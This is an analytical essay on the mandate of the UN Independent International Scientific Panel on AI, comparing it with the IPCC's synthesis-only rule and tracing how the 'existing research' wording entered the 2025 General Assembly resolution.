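# Synthesis rather than new research: the mandate of the UN scientific panel on AI

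## The IPCC's rule: assess published research, do none of your own

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel) is a United Nations body of 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity, who advise governments on the state of knowledge about AI. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 to work by "synthesizing and analysing existing research", so its job does not include running experiments or testing AI models. It is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has long worked under a similar limit. The question is what such a limit achieves, what it leaves out, and whether it suits AI.

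### Synthesis, original research and assessment

Original research means producing new evidence by running experiments, testing systems, surveying people or collecting data. Synthesis means finding, weighing and combining existing studies to say what is known, how firmly, and where experts disagree.

Suppose five studies test whether an AI assistant helps programmers finish their work sooner. Three find time savings of 20 to 30 per cent, one finds no effect, and one finds that programmers with the assistant took 10 per cent longer. A summary would list these results, whereas someone writing a synthesis would first read the methods. If the three favourable studies all gave students short exercises, while the other two followed experienced programmers working on their own companies' code, the five may hardly disagree. The synthesis can then conclude that the assistant probably speeds up short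 exercises for beginners and that its value to experienced staff is doubtful, with too few studies to settle the matter. None of the five papers contains that conclusion. Giving the experienced programmers the students' exercises, however, would be original research.

The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) divides a formal assessment of published research into six steps: frame the question, search the literature systematically, select studies by stated criteria, extract the data, appraise each study's quality, and then judge the whole body of evidence by a repeatable method. The document is a briefing for a workshop on assessment methods, and the IPCC has not endorsed it.

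In a scientific assessment, experts synthesise research to inform policy and judge how strong the evidence is. IPCC assessments are usually looser than the formal method. According to the workshop briefing, traditional literature reviews still dominate for empirical evidence (as opposed to climate modelling). Such reviews often lack a written protocol for choosing studies, so an assessment depends heavily on who the experts are and who checks their work.

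### How the IPCC came to its rule

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, with a wider mandate than it has now. Hughes recounts in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* that governments asked it to review the science and make recommendations, including "elements for inclusion in a possible future international convention on climate". After the IPCC delivered its first report in 1990, the General Assembly asked a new negotiating committee to draft policy responses, while the IPCC continued to supply the science. The committee's work led to the UN climate convention of 1992.

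The "Principles Governing IPCC Work", which the IPCC's member governments approved in 1998, reflect that division of labour. In the amended version (IPCC, 2013), the organisation's role is "to assess" the scientific, technical and socio-economic information relevant to climate change, and its reports should be neutral on policy. The Principles do not mention research, so they only imply the ban on doing it. In a fact sheet, the IPCC (2024) states explicitly that it "does not conduct its own research, run models or make measurements".

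The limit on research is separate from the limit on advice, though the two are easy to confuse. In a companion fact sheet, the IPCC (2024) describes its assessments as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Authors may set out the risks and discuss the options, but "they do not tell policymakers what actions to take". Another body could accept only one of these limits. For example, a national laboratory may do research and recommend nothing, while a commission of inquiry may make many recommendations based on other people's studies.

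### One report, step by step

The physical science volume of the Sixth Assessment Report, which the IPCC completed in August 2021, is a good example because the numbers are public.

Work on an IPCC report begins with a scoping meeting, where invited experts draft an outline. The 195 member governments then agree on the report's scope, so they have a say in its questions before any author has assessed a paper.

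The IPCC then asked governments and observer organisations to nominate authors for this volume in September 2017, and its elected scientific leadership made the selection in January 2018. By the IPCC's count, it chose 234 experts from 64 countries. Of these, 198 were to lead the writing and 36 were to be review editors, who check that the writers deal properly with criticism. About 41 per cent of the experts came from developing countries and economies in transition, and 63 per cent were new to the process.

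The authors then draft the text during and between four long meetings. Under the IPCC's written procedures (2013), the essence of a lead author's task is "synthesis of material drawn from available literature". For this volume, they synthesized some 14,000 publications, by the IPCC's count. The whole Sixth Assessment Report, including its volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions, cited over 66,000 sources.

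Each volume has a cut-off date for the literature it assesses. For the Sixth Assessment Report, a journal had to have accepted a paper by a date roughly one to three months before the authors finished the final draft. Governments still have to comment and meet after that, so even the newest evidence has aged by the time the report appears. No one can add later findings as corrections, because the procedure for fixing errors covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time.

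Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments together review the second. For the physical science volume, 1,891 individual experts and 47 governments sent 78,007 comments: 23,462 on the first draft, 51,387 on the second and 3,158 in the final round of government comments. That is almost 400 for each of the 198 writers. Writers must answer every comment, either accepting it or giving a reason for refusing, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers afterwards.

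The authors also rate their confidence in their main findings, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far the studies agree. Where they can express a finding as a probability, they use a second scale, on which "likely" means at least 66 per cent. They would give the invented finding about experienced programmers low confidence at best, because it rests on two studies that disagree.

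In the final step, governments accept the full report, here about 2,500 pages, as a whole and approve its Summary for Policymakers, about 30 pages, line by line. Authors attend to keep the summary consistent with the chapters. Within that constraint, governments influence the text. They negotiate by consensus, and Hughes notes that these negotiations have led to rewording and to the removal of whole sections. The summary is a joint product of scientists and governments, and it is the part most policymakers will read.

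A single report can take three to four years, and a full cycle of reports about seven. The current cycle began in July 2023 and should end in 2029 or 2030. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) described a session at which governments disagreed over the timetable. Many wanted the main reports in time for a 2028 stocktake under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted longer to review them. They failed to agree and approved only enough to keep work going through 2026. Drafting has continued, and in July 2026 the IPCC invited experts to register as reviewers of the first draft of the next physical science volume.

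### What counts as literature

IPCC authors must give priority to peer-reviewed work where it exists, but they may also use grey literature, meaning reports, company documents and preprints that have not been through a journal's peer review. The IPCC's written procedures expressly allow reports from governments and industry. Some of the evidence on how firms cut emissions, for example, is never published in a journal.

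When a source has not been peer-reviewed, the author team has the extra work of checking its quality and validity. If the source is not publicly available, the team must also give a copy to the IPCC's secretariat, which stores it after publication, and reviewers can ask to see it. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources, and blogs, social media, broadcasts and personal communications of results are never valid. The IPCC tightened these rules in 2011, after critics traced a false claim in its 2007 report, that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, to an environmental group's publication.

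So in practice, whether reviewers can inspect the evidence matters more than whether a journal has published it. A result that a company describes in conversation but will not document does not meet this standard, however important it may be.

### Reasons for the rule

The Principles give no reasons for leaving research to others, so one has to infer them from how the IPCC works.

The IPCC does no research of its own, so it has no findings of its own to defend. If it ran a climate model, its authors would have to judge that model against competing ones, and governments that disliked the assessment could call it self-serving. The rule protects the institution from this conflict of interest better than it protects individual authors. The IPCC picks authors partly for their publications, so they may have to assess their own papers or those of close colleagues. Outside review, independent review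 editors and the duty to record valid minority views are meant to catch the resulting bias, but they can catch only some of it.

The work is also cheap for the IPCC. The IPCC (2010) explained that it pays its authors and elected leaders nothing beyond travel expenses, and that most of its budget comes from voluntary government contributions. Its secretariat has 15 people. Much of the true cost falls on the universities that employ the authors and the governments that fund the support units behind each volume. Still, running laboratories, satellites or supercomputers would cost far more.

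The third reason is that the IPCC depends on research institutes to lend it hundreds of specialists for years at a time, and they would presumably be less willing to do so if it competed with them for grants and first publication. This is the most speculative of the three reasons, though it fits the way the IPCC recruits.

The rule also has a weakness, because an assessor can point to a gap in the evidence but cannot fill it. Hughes observes that data are still lacking for some of the regions most vulnerable to climate change, and that the concerns of developing countries get less attention in international journals. Language also narrows the evidence. Carbon Brief's *What 13,500 citations reveal about the IPCC's climate science report* found that 99.95 per cent of the works cited in the 2021 physical science volume were in English, and estimated that 11 were not. IPCC authors assess more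 papers than they cite, so the real imbalance may be a little smaller.

### Where the boundary blurs

The IPCC has not always followed this rule. In 2000 it published the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. Its own writing team worked with six modelling groups to build the report's 40 projections of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. Climate modellers around the world ran their models on these projections, and the IPCC then assessed the results in its next reports.

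In April 2006, governments decided to leave the building of new scenarios to researchers. Modelling groups now organise the work themselves through joint projects in which many models run the same scenarios. The IPCC has kept an interest in the work, and in 2023 it held a workshop on how researchers could improve their scenario practices and databases.

The IPCC's work on emissions inventories is a milder, standing exception. A dedicated task force writes the methods countries use to calculate their own emissions. Two new sets are due in 2027, one on short-lived pollutants that affect the climate and one on carbon removal and capture. The written procedures also let IPCC groups commission software and databases to support such methods. A manual for producing national data goes well beyond a review of other people's findings, even though none of this work involves measuring the atmosphere.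 Governments rely on the manual when they report under the climate convention.

A subtler problem is that the IPCC can prompt new research without doing any itself, as it did with its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. When governments concluded the Paris Agreement in December 2015, they invited the IPCC to report on that level of warming, which few researchers had studied separately from 2°C. Modelling groups ran new simulations for the report and published the results in time for the IPCC to assess them. Social scientists call this kind of influence "de facto governance", meaning that an assessment body steers a field without acknowledging it.

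### What AI tools leave for an assessment to do

The volume of climate research has begun to strain the IPCC's procedure. According to the workshop briefing's estimates, the literature doubles every five to six years, and a single year now brings about as many new studies as the IPCC assessed in its first four cycles combined. AI agents can carry out some systematic reviews in hours instead of months. If an assessment were only a good literature review, there would be little reason for hundreds of scientists to spend years on it.

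In *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues argue that the IPCC's core function is to create a consensus that is scientifically authoritative and politically legitimate. They develop the point in a journal article, *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (2026). Hundreds of researchers from different disciplines arrive at a shared understanding by arguing over the chapters. Governments then approve the summary, and afterwards they rarely dispute it when they negotiate with one another. An AI system might write an equally good or better text without creating that consensus.

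The workshop briefing makes a different and weaker case. It lists things that AI "cannot" do, such as judging a study's rigour, resolving scientific disagreements or assigning confidence ratings, and treats these limits as inherent in how the systems work. That assumption is risky because, as the briefing itself says, the technology changes monthly. One of the claims, that AI cannot understand context beyond its training data, is already hard to reconcile with the tools described a page earlier, which retrieve new documents and work from them. The briefing's argument about responsibility is stronger, because a named author can answer a reviewer's objection and take the blame for a bad judgement, however capable the software becomes.

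The IPCC's current guidance for its special report on cities, due in March 2027, lets authors use AI for tasks such as searching, translating and organising data, provided they document and verify the results. They should not use it to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. Each chapter team must declare its use of AI, and support staff check the submissions.

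Such rules cannot stop outsiders from feeding the same papers to an AI system and publishing a rival report. Buck and colleagues call these "shadow versions" and expect that groups with a political agenda could use them to contest the official findings. Their paper is a set of thought experiments and does not test whether governments would prefer a slow report they had negotiated to a faster one produced without negotiation. They point out that a "living" database updated with each new study would end the wait of several years between reports, but negotiators would lose the fixed account of the science that they had all agreed to work from.

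## How the wording entered the UN resolution, 2024–2025

The Panel's version of the IPCC's rule came out of negotiations at the UN in New York between January and August 2025. The UN published the drafts as they appeared, so readers can see when each phrase was added, but not who proposed it.

### The proposal and the Compact

The idea came from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary group of experts that the Secretary-General had convened in 2023. They recommended a panel that "would not necessarily conduct its own research", which leaves some room for original work, but would prompt and connect the work of others. They wanted the panel to "aggregate, distil and translate" developments in AI and point out where more research was needed, and a steering committee to draw up a research agenda. They also hoped the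 panel would encourage more work in public institutions, because the cost of computing had helped move fundamental AI research into private companies.

The advisory body listed the IPCC as one of several precedents, along with the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, and concluded that none of them suited AI perfectly or should be "replicated directly".

Also in September 2024, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they decided to create both the Panel and the Global Dialogue, a yearly UN meeting on AI governance. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, reproduces the relevant paragraph in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*. The Panel was to make its assessments by drawing on "existing national, regional and international initiatives and research networks". "Existing" describes the initiatives and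 networks, so the research itself could still be new. The paragraph does not mention the IPCC, and it leaves open whether the Panel may produce evidence of its own.

### What governments first asked for

Costa Rica and Spain led the talks as co-facilitators. They consulted member states on 17 January and 19 February 2025, and outside organisations on 18 February, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*.

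At the February meeting with governments, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 (2025) and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries. The bloc assumed that the Panel would be "synthesizing existing research", but also wanted it to have "the capacity to commission studies" to fill knowledge gaps that mattered to developing countries. Commissioning a study means paying someone else to produce new evidence. The Panel would have chosen the questions and later had to judge work it had ordered.

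In the same statement, the bloc called for a structure like the IPCC's, with a plenary of governments, a bureau elected by member states, and working groups of independent scientists. So it wanted the IPCC's government-led structure but not the IPCC's limit on research.

Nine days later the co-facilitators circulated the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which they described as a consolidation of the consultations and not necessarily draft language. The paper would have allowed the Panel to "initiate targeted research on capacity-building gaps", meaning gaps in the skills, computing power and institutions that countries need to use and govern AI. The Panel would also have done horizon scanning and given early warnings about fast-moving technologies. The research function looks like a narrower form of what the developing countries had requested,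 although the co-facilitators did not attribute it to anyone.

The Group of 77 replied on 14 March. It called the paper a good foundation and did not object to the research function, but it did not repeat its own request to commission studies. Most of its comments on the Panel concerned control. It insisted on the plenary and the elected bureau, and it "strongly" rejected a selection committee for experts. It also asked for fellowships or training programmes. The Group promised more detailed proposals in writing, so its silence on commissioned studies is weak evidence that it had given up on them, but they were evidently not its top priority.

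### The zero draft and the business lobby

The co-facilitators issued the zero draft, the first full negotiating text, on 19 March. It dropped the power to initiate research but kept several looser phrases. The Panel would make its assessments partly by "undertaking analysis" and by identifying capacity gaps and "model biases". It would have two committees. According to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary by CADE, a civil society project that followed the talks, the smaller committee would have 20 experts, who would "define research areas" and set up working groups to match. An annual report would synthesize "key AI research trends".

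These phrases have two possible readings. To "define research areas" might mean choosing which topics to review or setting a programme of new studies. Identifying a model's biases could mean reading published tests, but an ambitious panel might have taken it as permission to run its own.

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents businesses, noticed the ambiguity. In clause-by-clause comments on 1 April, the day governments held their first reading of the zero draft, it proposed "a clear reference that the Panel does not conduct new research" and instead "aggregates, translates and distils" existing knowledge. The ICC used the advisory body's three verbs in a different order but left out its "not necessarily". It also asked what "model biases" meant, and proposed that the Panel collate information from bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and some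 governments' AI safety institutes.

The ICC based its comments mainly on the need for clarity and the risk of duplicating other bodies' work. Businesses also had a more direct interest, since AI developers' products would be the obvious subjects of any tests the Panel ran, but the ICC did not make that argument. Elsewhere in the table, it asked that private-sector scientists have a place on the Panel because companies have much of the expertise.

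### "Existing research" arrives

Governments read the zero draft five times between 1 April and 12 May, and the co-facilitators issued revision 1 on 15 May. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), the Panel would now produce one annual summary report "synthesising and analysing existing research", with thematic briefs (shorter papers on single subjects) as it saw fit. The revision also merged the two committees into one body of 40.

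The ICC had asked for a limit on research six weeks before one appeared, but the timing alone does not show that it caused the change, and several details count against giving it much of the credit. The Group of 77 had used the words "synthesizing existing research" in February, well before the ICC's paper. The co-facilitators had also removed the power to initiate research from the zero draft before the ICC commented on it. The ICC never got the explicit sentence it wanted. Governments kept a reference to analysis, which the ICC had wanted to make more specific, and they did not name the OECD or the safety institutes.

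It is more likely that most governments expected a synthesis from the start, and that the developing countries' extra request was dropped because they used their bargaining power on other things. The Panel's small expected budget may also have been a factor, since commissioned studies cost money. The ICC's paper may have helped to settle the wording, but the published drafts do not show which delegations took up its points.

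### The later revisions

Revision 2 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, dated 4 June, limited the Panel's advice by adding the word "non-prescriptive", about three weeks after the limit on research was added. Under the same revision, the Secretary-General was to support the Panel "within existing resources". The revision also removed revision 1's proposal for a "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary body of the General Assembly that would have met twice a year and given input to the Panel. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) noted that the text had fewer details than before.

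Revision 3, of 24 June, added "evidence-based" to the description of the assessments and let the Panel set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. It also changed the Assembly's wording on the disclosure of conflicts of interest from "encourages" to "requires".

Revision 3 also added the phrase "conducting research" to a separate paragraph on capacity-building. The awkwardly worded sentence had the work of the Panel and the Global Dialogue "contribute with" UN agencies to a list of activities that included research. It could be read, at a stretch, as giving the Panel a research role. In revision 4, of 17 July, the co-facilitators rewrote the paragraph so that the Assembly encouraged the agencies to do the research and to take the Panel's contributions into consideration. The paragraph on the Panel's mandate was the same in both drafts.

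A fifth revision followed on 1 August, according to a copy of the UN's document list in *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025). On 26 August the Assembly adopted the text by consensus as resolution 79/325.

### What paragraph 1(a) permits

Paragraph 1(a) of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the Panel's mandate, which is to issue "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The resolution does not expressly ban original research.

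The wording still naturally implies a ban on new research. The Assembly defined the Panel's task by what it produces, and the word "existing" would be redundant if the Panel could also generate new findings. The drafting history supports this reading, because governments had the option of a research function in February and left it out. The capacity-building paragraph also supports it, because it leaves research to UN agencies.

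Some activities are hard to classify. The Panel would plainly exceed its mandate if it rented computing time and tested a chatbot. Statistically pooling the test scores from 50 published papers would produce a new number, but "analysing" surely covers that. A survey of a thousand AI researchers would be more doubtful, since it would collect previously unrecorded opinions. Members serve in a personal capacity, so one of them could run an experiment at a university and publish it, and the Panel could then cite it.

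The Assembly also left "existing research" undefined. The resolution has no equivalent of the IPCC's rules on grey literature or its cut-off dates, so the Panel must decide whether a preprint or a company's own test report counts. For AI, this matters more than the question of a ban, because developers hold many of the results that an assessment would need.

The list of subjects also changed. In the zero draft, the Panel was to assess AI's "capabilities" along with its opportunities, risks and impacts, but the word was gone by revision 2 and did not return. The omission probably has little practical effect, because the Panel can hardly discuss risks without discussing what the systems can do. The resolution also leaves out the horizon scanning and early warnings in the Elements Paper. Yet the UN's public description of the Panel is broader than the mandate that governments approved. Its *FAQ*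 calls the Panel an "early-warning system and evidence engine" and refers to its analysis of AI capabilities.

### Time, money and access

The Panel must produce a report every year and present it at the Global Dialogue. Read literally, the Assembly's wording makes the thematic briefs part of that report, because it describes one summary report "including thematic briefs". The UN treats them as separate papers that the Panel may issue when it thinks they are necessary, which is a more useful interpretation for a field that changes this quickly. The co-chairs also update the General Assembly and hear governments' views up to twice a year. All of this work covers only non-military AI.

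The Panel depends on the UN's existing staff and money. The Assembly also invited voluntary contributions from governments, companies and foundations, on condition that these are public. An AI company could therefore help fund the body that assesses its products.

The Panel cannot demand data. It may "consult informally with external experts", and a company's scientists could tell it a good deal, but no company or government has to answer its questions or hand over documents. The Assembly also made no provision for the Panel to receive and protect confidential material. A mandate to do original research would not have solved this problem by itself, because researchers cannot test a system they cannot access.

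The Panel has more freedom than the IPCC in one respect, because governments do not approve the Panel's summary line by line. According to the UN's FAQ, the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

### Why the text stayed vague

The resolution also lacks rules of procedure for choosing evidence, reviewing drafts or settling disagreements. Tony Oweke represented the developing countries in the talks and is now a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. He writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments "adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency" because they could not agree on an extensive set of principles.

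In this account, the main dispute was over the Panel's independence from governments. The developing countries wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative and governance guidance. They also wanted a greater say in nominating experts. The Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of governments sets the rules. The Panel has no such plenary, so its co-chairs and vice-chairs have to work out the rules themselves.

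Oweke negotiated for one side, which first requested a plenary of governments with an elected bureau. That would have been a strong link, not a "tenuous" one. That side may well have softened its position by the summer, and the short-lived Plenary on AI in revision 1 looks like an intermediate compromise. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Denmark, speaking for the European Union on the opposing side, said that the EU had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

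Governments found it easier to agree on keeping large technology companies at a distance. Oweke doubts that they succeeded, because four of the 40 experts hold their main jobs at big US technology firms. The Assembly had allowed no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation, which limits each company's seats but not the industry's total.

Governments also distrusted UN agencies, which compete for mandates and donors. They wanted the UN to handle only logistics and, according to Oweke, did not want the secretariat placed in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Revision 2 therefore dropped the names of that office and two UN agencies from the clause on support. The final text lets the Secretary-General decide the arrangement, and the office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from the two agencies.

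Oweke does not describe any fight over the limit on research. According to the article, the Panel reviews existing work so that it can report every year and keep pace with the technology, unlike the IPCC, whose cycles are much longer. That fits the drafts, in which the research function disappeared early while governments kept arguing about who would appoint and guide the experts.

### The appointment vote and the 2027 review

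The consensus lasted less than six months. On 12 February 2026 the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts, chosen from over 2,600 applicants, came before the Assembly, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), the US representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Newsday reported that US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

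The United States objected to the UN working on AI in this way at all, fearing that the organisation would "regulate or stifle" a technology on which economic and strategic competition depends. A synthesis-only, non-prescriptive mandate is about as mild as such a body can have, but it did not satisfy the country where many of the leading AI developers are based. US opposition may make it harder for the Panel to get voluntary help from the US government, though the vote does not bind US companies.

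Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that a vote had been held and repeated the bloc's demand that developing countries have a fair part in shaping AI governance. Spain, also speaking for Costa Rica, answered that AI requires frameworks "that no State can build by itself". China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" for the Panel. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of a possible conflict of interest involving the expert Russia had nominated.

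The resolution did not set out how the panel should write reports, use evidence or handle differences of opinion. The United Kingdom's reply dealt most directly with this gap. Its representative urged the new members to agree on procedures for all three and to publish them.

Governments can reconsider the mandate in 2027, when the Assembly holds a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session. In revision 2, the Panel and the Global Dialogue "shall be reviewed" then. From revision 3 onwards, the Assembly "may" consider and decide whether to continue their terms of reference. This change brought the text closer to the position of the Group of 77, which had said in March 2025 that neither body needed such a review.

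The members' terms run until February 2029, so a decision in 2027 could change their task partway through. The Assembly could then give the Panel the power to commission studies, add the explicit ban that the ICC wanted, or leave paragraph 1(a) alone. The resolution has no expiry date, so the Panel probably continues if governments decide nothing. But "continuation" is an odd word for a mandate that would continue anyway, and a government that wanted to close the Panel could argue that the mandate needs renewing.

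## Rival designs for the panel, and the arguments for and against synthesis only

Governments that reopen the mandate in 2027 can compare it with several other designs that academics, think tanks and campaign groups proposed between 2023 and 2025. Most of these also had the panel working from existing research. They differed more over how evidence would reach the panel and who would judge it.

### A thin research base

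*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI similar to the IPCC. The 11 co-authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The commission's experts would assess evidence produced by outside researchers. The co-authors saw a difficulty in the "relative lack of existing scientific research on the risks of advanced AI", and contrasted it with the 14,000 papers behind the IPCC's latest physical science volume.

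They suggested that the commission hold workshops, publish research agendas and write a conceptual framework, so that scattered studies would at least use the same terms. None of this would produce data, so they also proposed a separate body, the AI Safety Project, which would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models.

Ho and colleagues had doubts about both bodies. The Project might not get adequate access to models, and it might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they were most useful. The commission might never reach a consensus, because AI has no established discipline like climate science to shield the experts from their governments' influence. They thought less formal advisory panels might respond faster, though these would carry less political authority.

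### Two reports instead of one

A year later, experts at a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University concluded that no single body could do the job. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes two trade-offs. Insisting on peer review makes an assessment more rigorous but "rules out the most current proprietary information" from the leading developers. Involving every government gives the findings political weight but slows the work.

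They therefore wanted two reports. The UN would produce a broad report on AI's risks and benefits every several years, and governments would help shape the text, as they do at the IPCC. Independent scientists at another institution would report at least once a year on the risks of the most advanced systems. Even this more frequent report would "synthesize existing research rather than conduct new studies".

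Pouget and colleagues proposed getting companies' data through "trusted intermediaries", possibly the AI safety institutes that some governments had set up. An intermediary would collect test results and usage figures from developers, then filter and anonymise them before publication. Companies would have to trust it with their secrets, and readers would have to accept its summary without being able to check it. This arrangement would be hard to reconcile with the IPCC's rule that reviewers can ask to see any unpublished source.

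The Panel reports every year and governments do not approve its text, which is nearly the opposite of what Pouget and colleagues advised. They had warned that a scientist-led process at the UN could dilute the treatment of AI's risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving member states. They also conceded that if the world could have only one report, a UN-led one was probably the most viable.

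### Seats for industry

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, responded to the zero draft by proposing a much larger organisation. Four working groups, each with 15 to 20 outside experts, would gather and summarise the evidence on capabilities and risks, social impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development. They would report every six months. A committee of another 15 to 20 experts, none of them currently tied to industry or government, would turn this material into an annual report. The design would need 75 to 100 experts in total, about twice as many as the Panel has.

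A council of 40 elected member states would then approve the report. Any member could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority. Unlike under the IPCC's consensus rule, a single government could not block a sentence, although a two-thirds majority could overrule the scientists.

Morse and colleagues proposed gathering unpublished knowledge through regular contact with industry. An industry council would meet the experts at least three times a year, on the theory that companies share more in routine meetings. Each working group could also include up to three people with industry ties. This would probably bring in newer information than journals contain, but companies would choose what to mention, and outsiders could not check what was said in meetings.

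The group on capabilities and risks might also propose "possible thresholds for evaluating capabilities and risk". Experts can find candidate thresholds in the literature, but choosing one means deciding how much risk is acceptable. That decision is hard to reconcile with the Panel's non-prescriptive role, even if the experts run no tests of their own.

Robert Trager of Oxford co-wrote all three papers, so their agreement on synthesis is weaker evidence of a wide consensus than it looks.

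### Who collects and who analyses

The month after the Assembly created the Panel, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University sorted the UN's existing ways of monitoring risk into four approaches, based on who collects the data and who analyses it. Her article, *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, appeared in The Global Observatory.

| Who collects | Who analyses | Example given | Main drawback |
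|---|---|---|---|
| UN | UN, for the whole world | IPCC | Can miss local conditions |
| UN | UN, country by country | Monitoring of food insecurity | Needs a lot of money and coordination |
| National bodies | National bodies, then the UN combines the results | Self-assessments of nuclear risk | Uneven quality, late or incomplete reports |
| UN | National bodies | World Bank data portals | May offer no shared evaluation of the risk |

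Fournier-Tombs expected the Panel to begin with the first approach and add the second and third over time. Observatories such as those run by the OECD and UNESCO could do the country-by-country monitoring instead of the Panel, and publish the data for it to use.

The IPCC fits awkwardly in the first row because it collects no data. The Panel's mandate amounts to a fifth arrangement, in which researchers around the world gather evidence for their own reasons and a UN body synthesizes it. This is cheap, but it leaves the Panel dependent on what those researchers happened to study. Fournier-Tombs wants to know whether AI policies reduce harm, which requires similar measurements in the same countries year after year. Separate papers are unlikely to provide those measurements.

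### Requests for more than a review

Some of the groups that answered the UN's consultation in early 2025 wanted a more active body. One of them, the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, asked for "continuous research", technical evaluations and periodic "risk and safety audits" (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025, *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference*). It also wanted the panel to act as an accountability board that would resolve disputes over matters such as algorithmic discrimination and breaches of privacy.

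They saw that this would require money and information, and asked governments for dedicated funding and data-sharing agreements. Combining the roles would still have caused trouble, because a company that expects the panel to rule on complaints against it has good reason to tell the panel as little as possible.

The position of the Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition, is less clear. According to IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum's Submission to the UN Survey*, several Forum members wanted the mandate to focus on "evidence-based research and policy recommendations". The recommendations would go beyond what governments later allowed, but "research" may mean only the systematic analysis of AI's effects that these members also request, which the Panel could do from existing studies.

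Others used "research" just as loosely. Nabil (2025) wrote *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role* for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a Washington group that wanted the UN to stay out of regulation, yet still had the panel's working groups conducting "research and analysis". The Forum's members asked for more advice than the Panel may give, but given this loose usage, they were not clearly asking for new experiments or surveys. They wanted to keep industry-backed experts off the panel and consult companies from outside, whereas Morse and colleagues wanted to give some of those experts seats.

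### The synthesis that already existed

The International AI Safety Report already provided much of what Pouget and colleagues wanted from their second report. Governments commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The UK government said that the IPCC and similar bodies had inspired the report's guiding principles.

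Those principles, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), call for "up-to-date syntheses of scientific literature" and rule out policy recommendations. Because the field moves quickly, they allow sources that have not been peer reviewed, but "only high-quality sources", without defining high quality. The chair has the final decision on content, while experts nominated by governments comment on drafts and can have their disagreement noted. This is much faster than approving a summary line by line, but it puts a lot of trust in one scientist's judgement. As Pouget and colleagues pointed out, the first version also could not take in proprietary or classified data.

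The latest edition came out on 3 February 2026 and has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The literature is evidently less thin than in 2023, though the IPCC volume drew on almost ten times as many publications. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) used evidence published before December 2025 in the report, so the newest evidence was about two months old on publication and is a year old now.

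Bengio and colleagues call their report a synthesis, but they also went slightly beyond reviewing. To fill gaps in its evidence, they included scenarios developed with the OECD and forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, and they describe this work as new research.

Nabil warned the UN against duplicating existing AI initiatives, without naming this one. It overlaps with the Panel, since both synthesise research for governments and avoid recommendations. Bengio also co-chairs the Panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa.

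The 2026 edition partly answers the charge. Bengio and colleagues narrowed it to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the Panel, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. It still covers jobs and human autonomy, which are also subjects for the Panel. The same scientist heads both, which makes the work easier to divide, but governments should therefore not treat agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation.

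### Arguments for synthesis only

The main argument from the IPCC is that assessors should be independent of the findings they assess. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) drew a related argument from the UN's committee on atomic radiation, which has kept its scientific authority for nearly seven decades while leaving safety standards to others. That record supports separating assessment from regulation, but it is little evidence on whether assessors should also be allowed to do research.

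Banning research does not make a body independent either. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in July that the Panel had not yet settled how to secure and demonstrate its independence.

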